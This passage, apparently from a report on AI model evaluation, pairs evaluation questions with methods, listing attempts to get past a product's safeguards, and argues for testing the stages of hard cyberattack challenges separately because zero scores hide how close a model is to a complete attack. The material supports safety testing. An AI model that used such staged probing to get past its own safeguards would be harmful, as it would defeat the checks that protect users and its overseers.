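| Whether the released product is safe enough | Attempts to get past its safeguards |
| What slower growth in compute would change | Experiments that vary compute, algorithms and later training separately |

A safety margin is most often missing in the second row. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of Irregular's elite challenges, so their scores give no trend to extrapolate. Testing the stages of those challenges separately would show how much a model still lacks. If a model is only one stage short of a complete attack, the company should start preparing its safeguards while the overall score is still zero.
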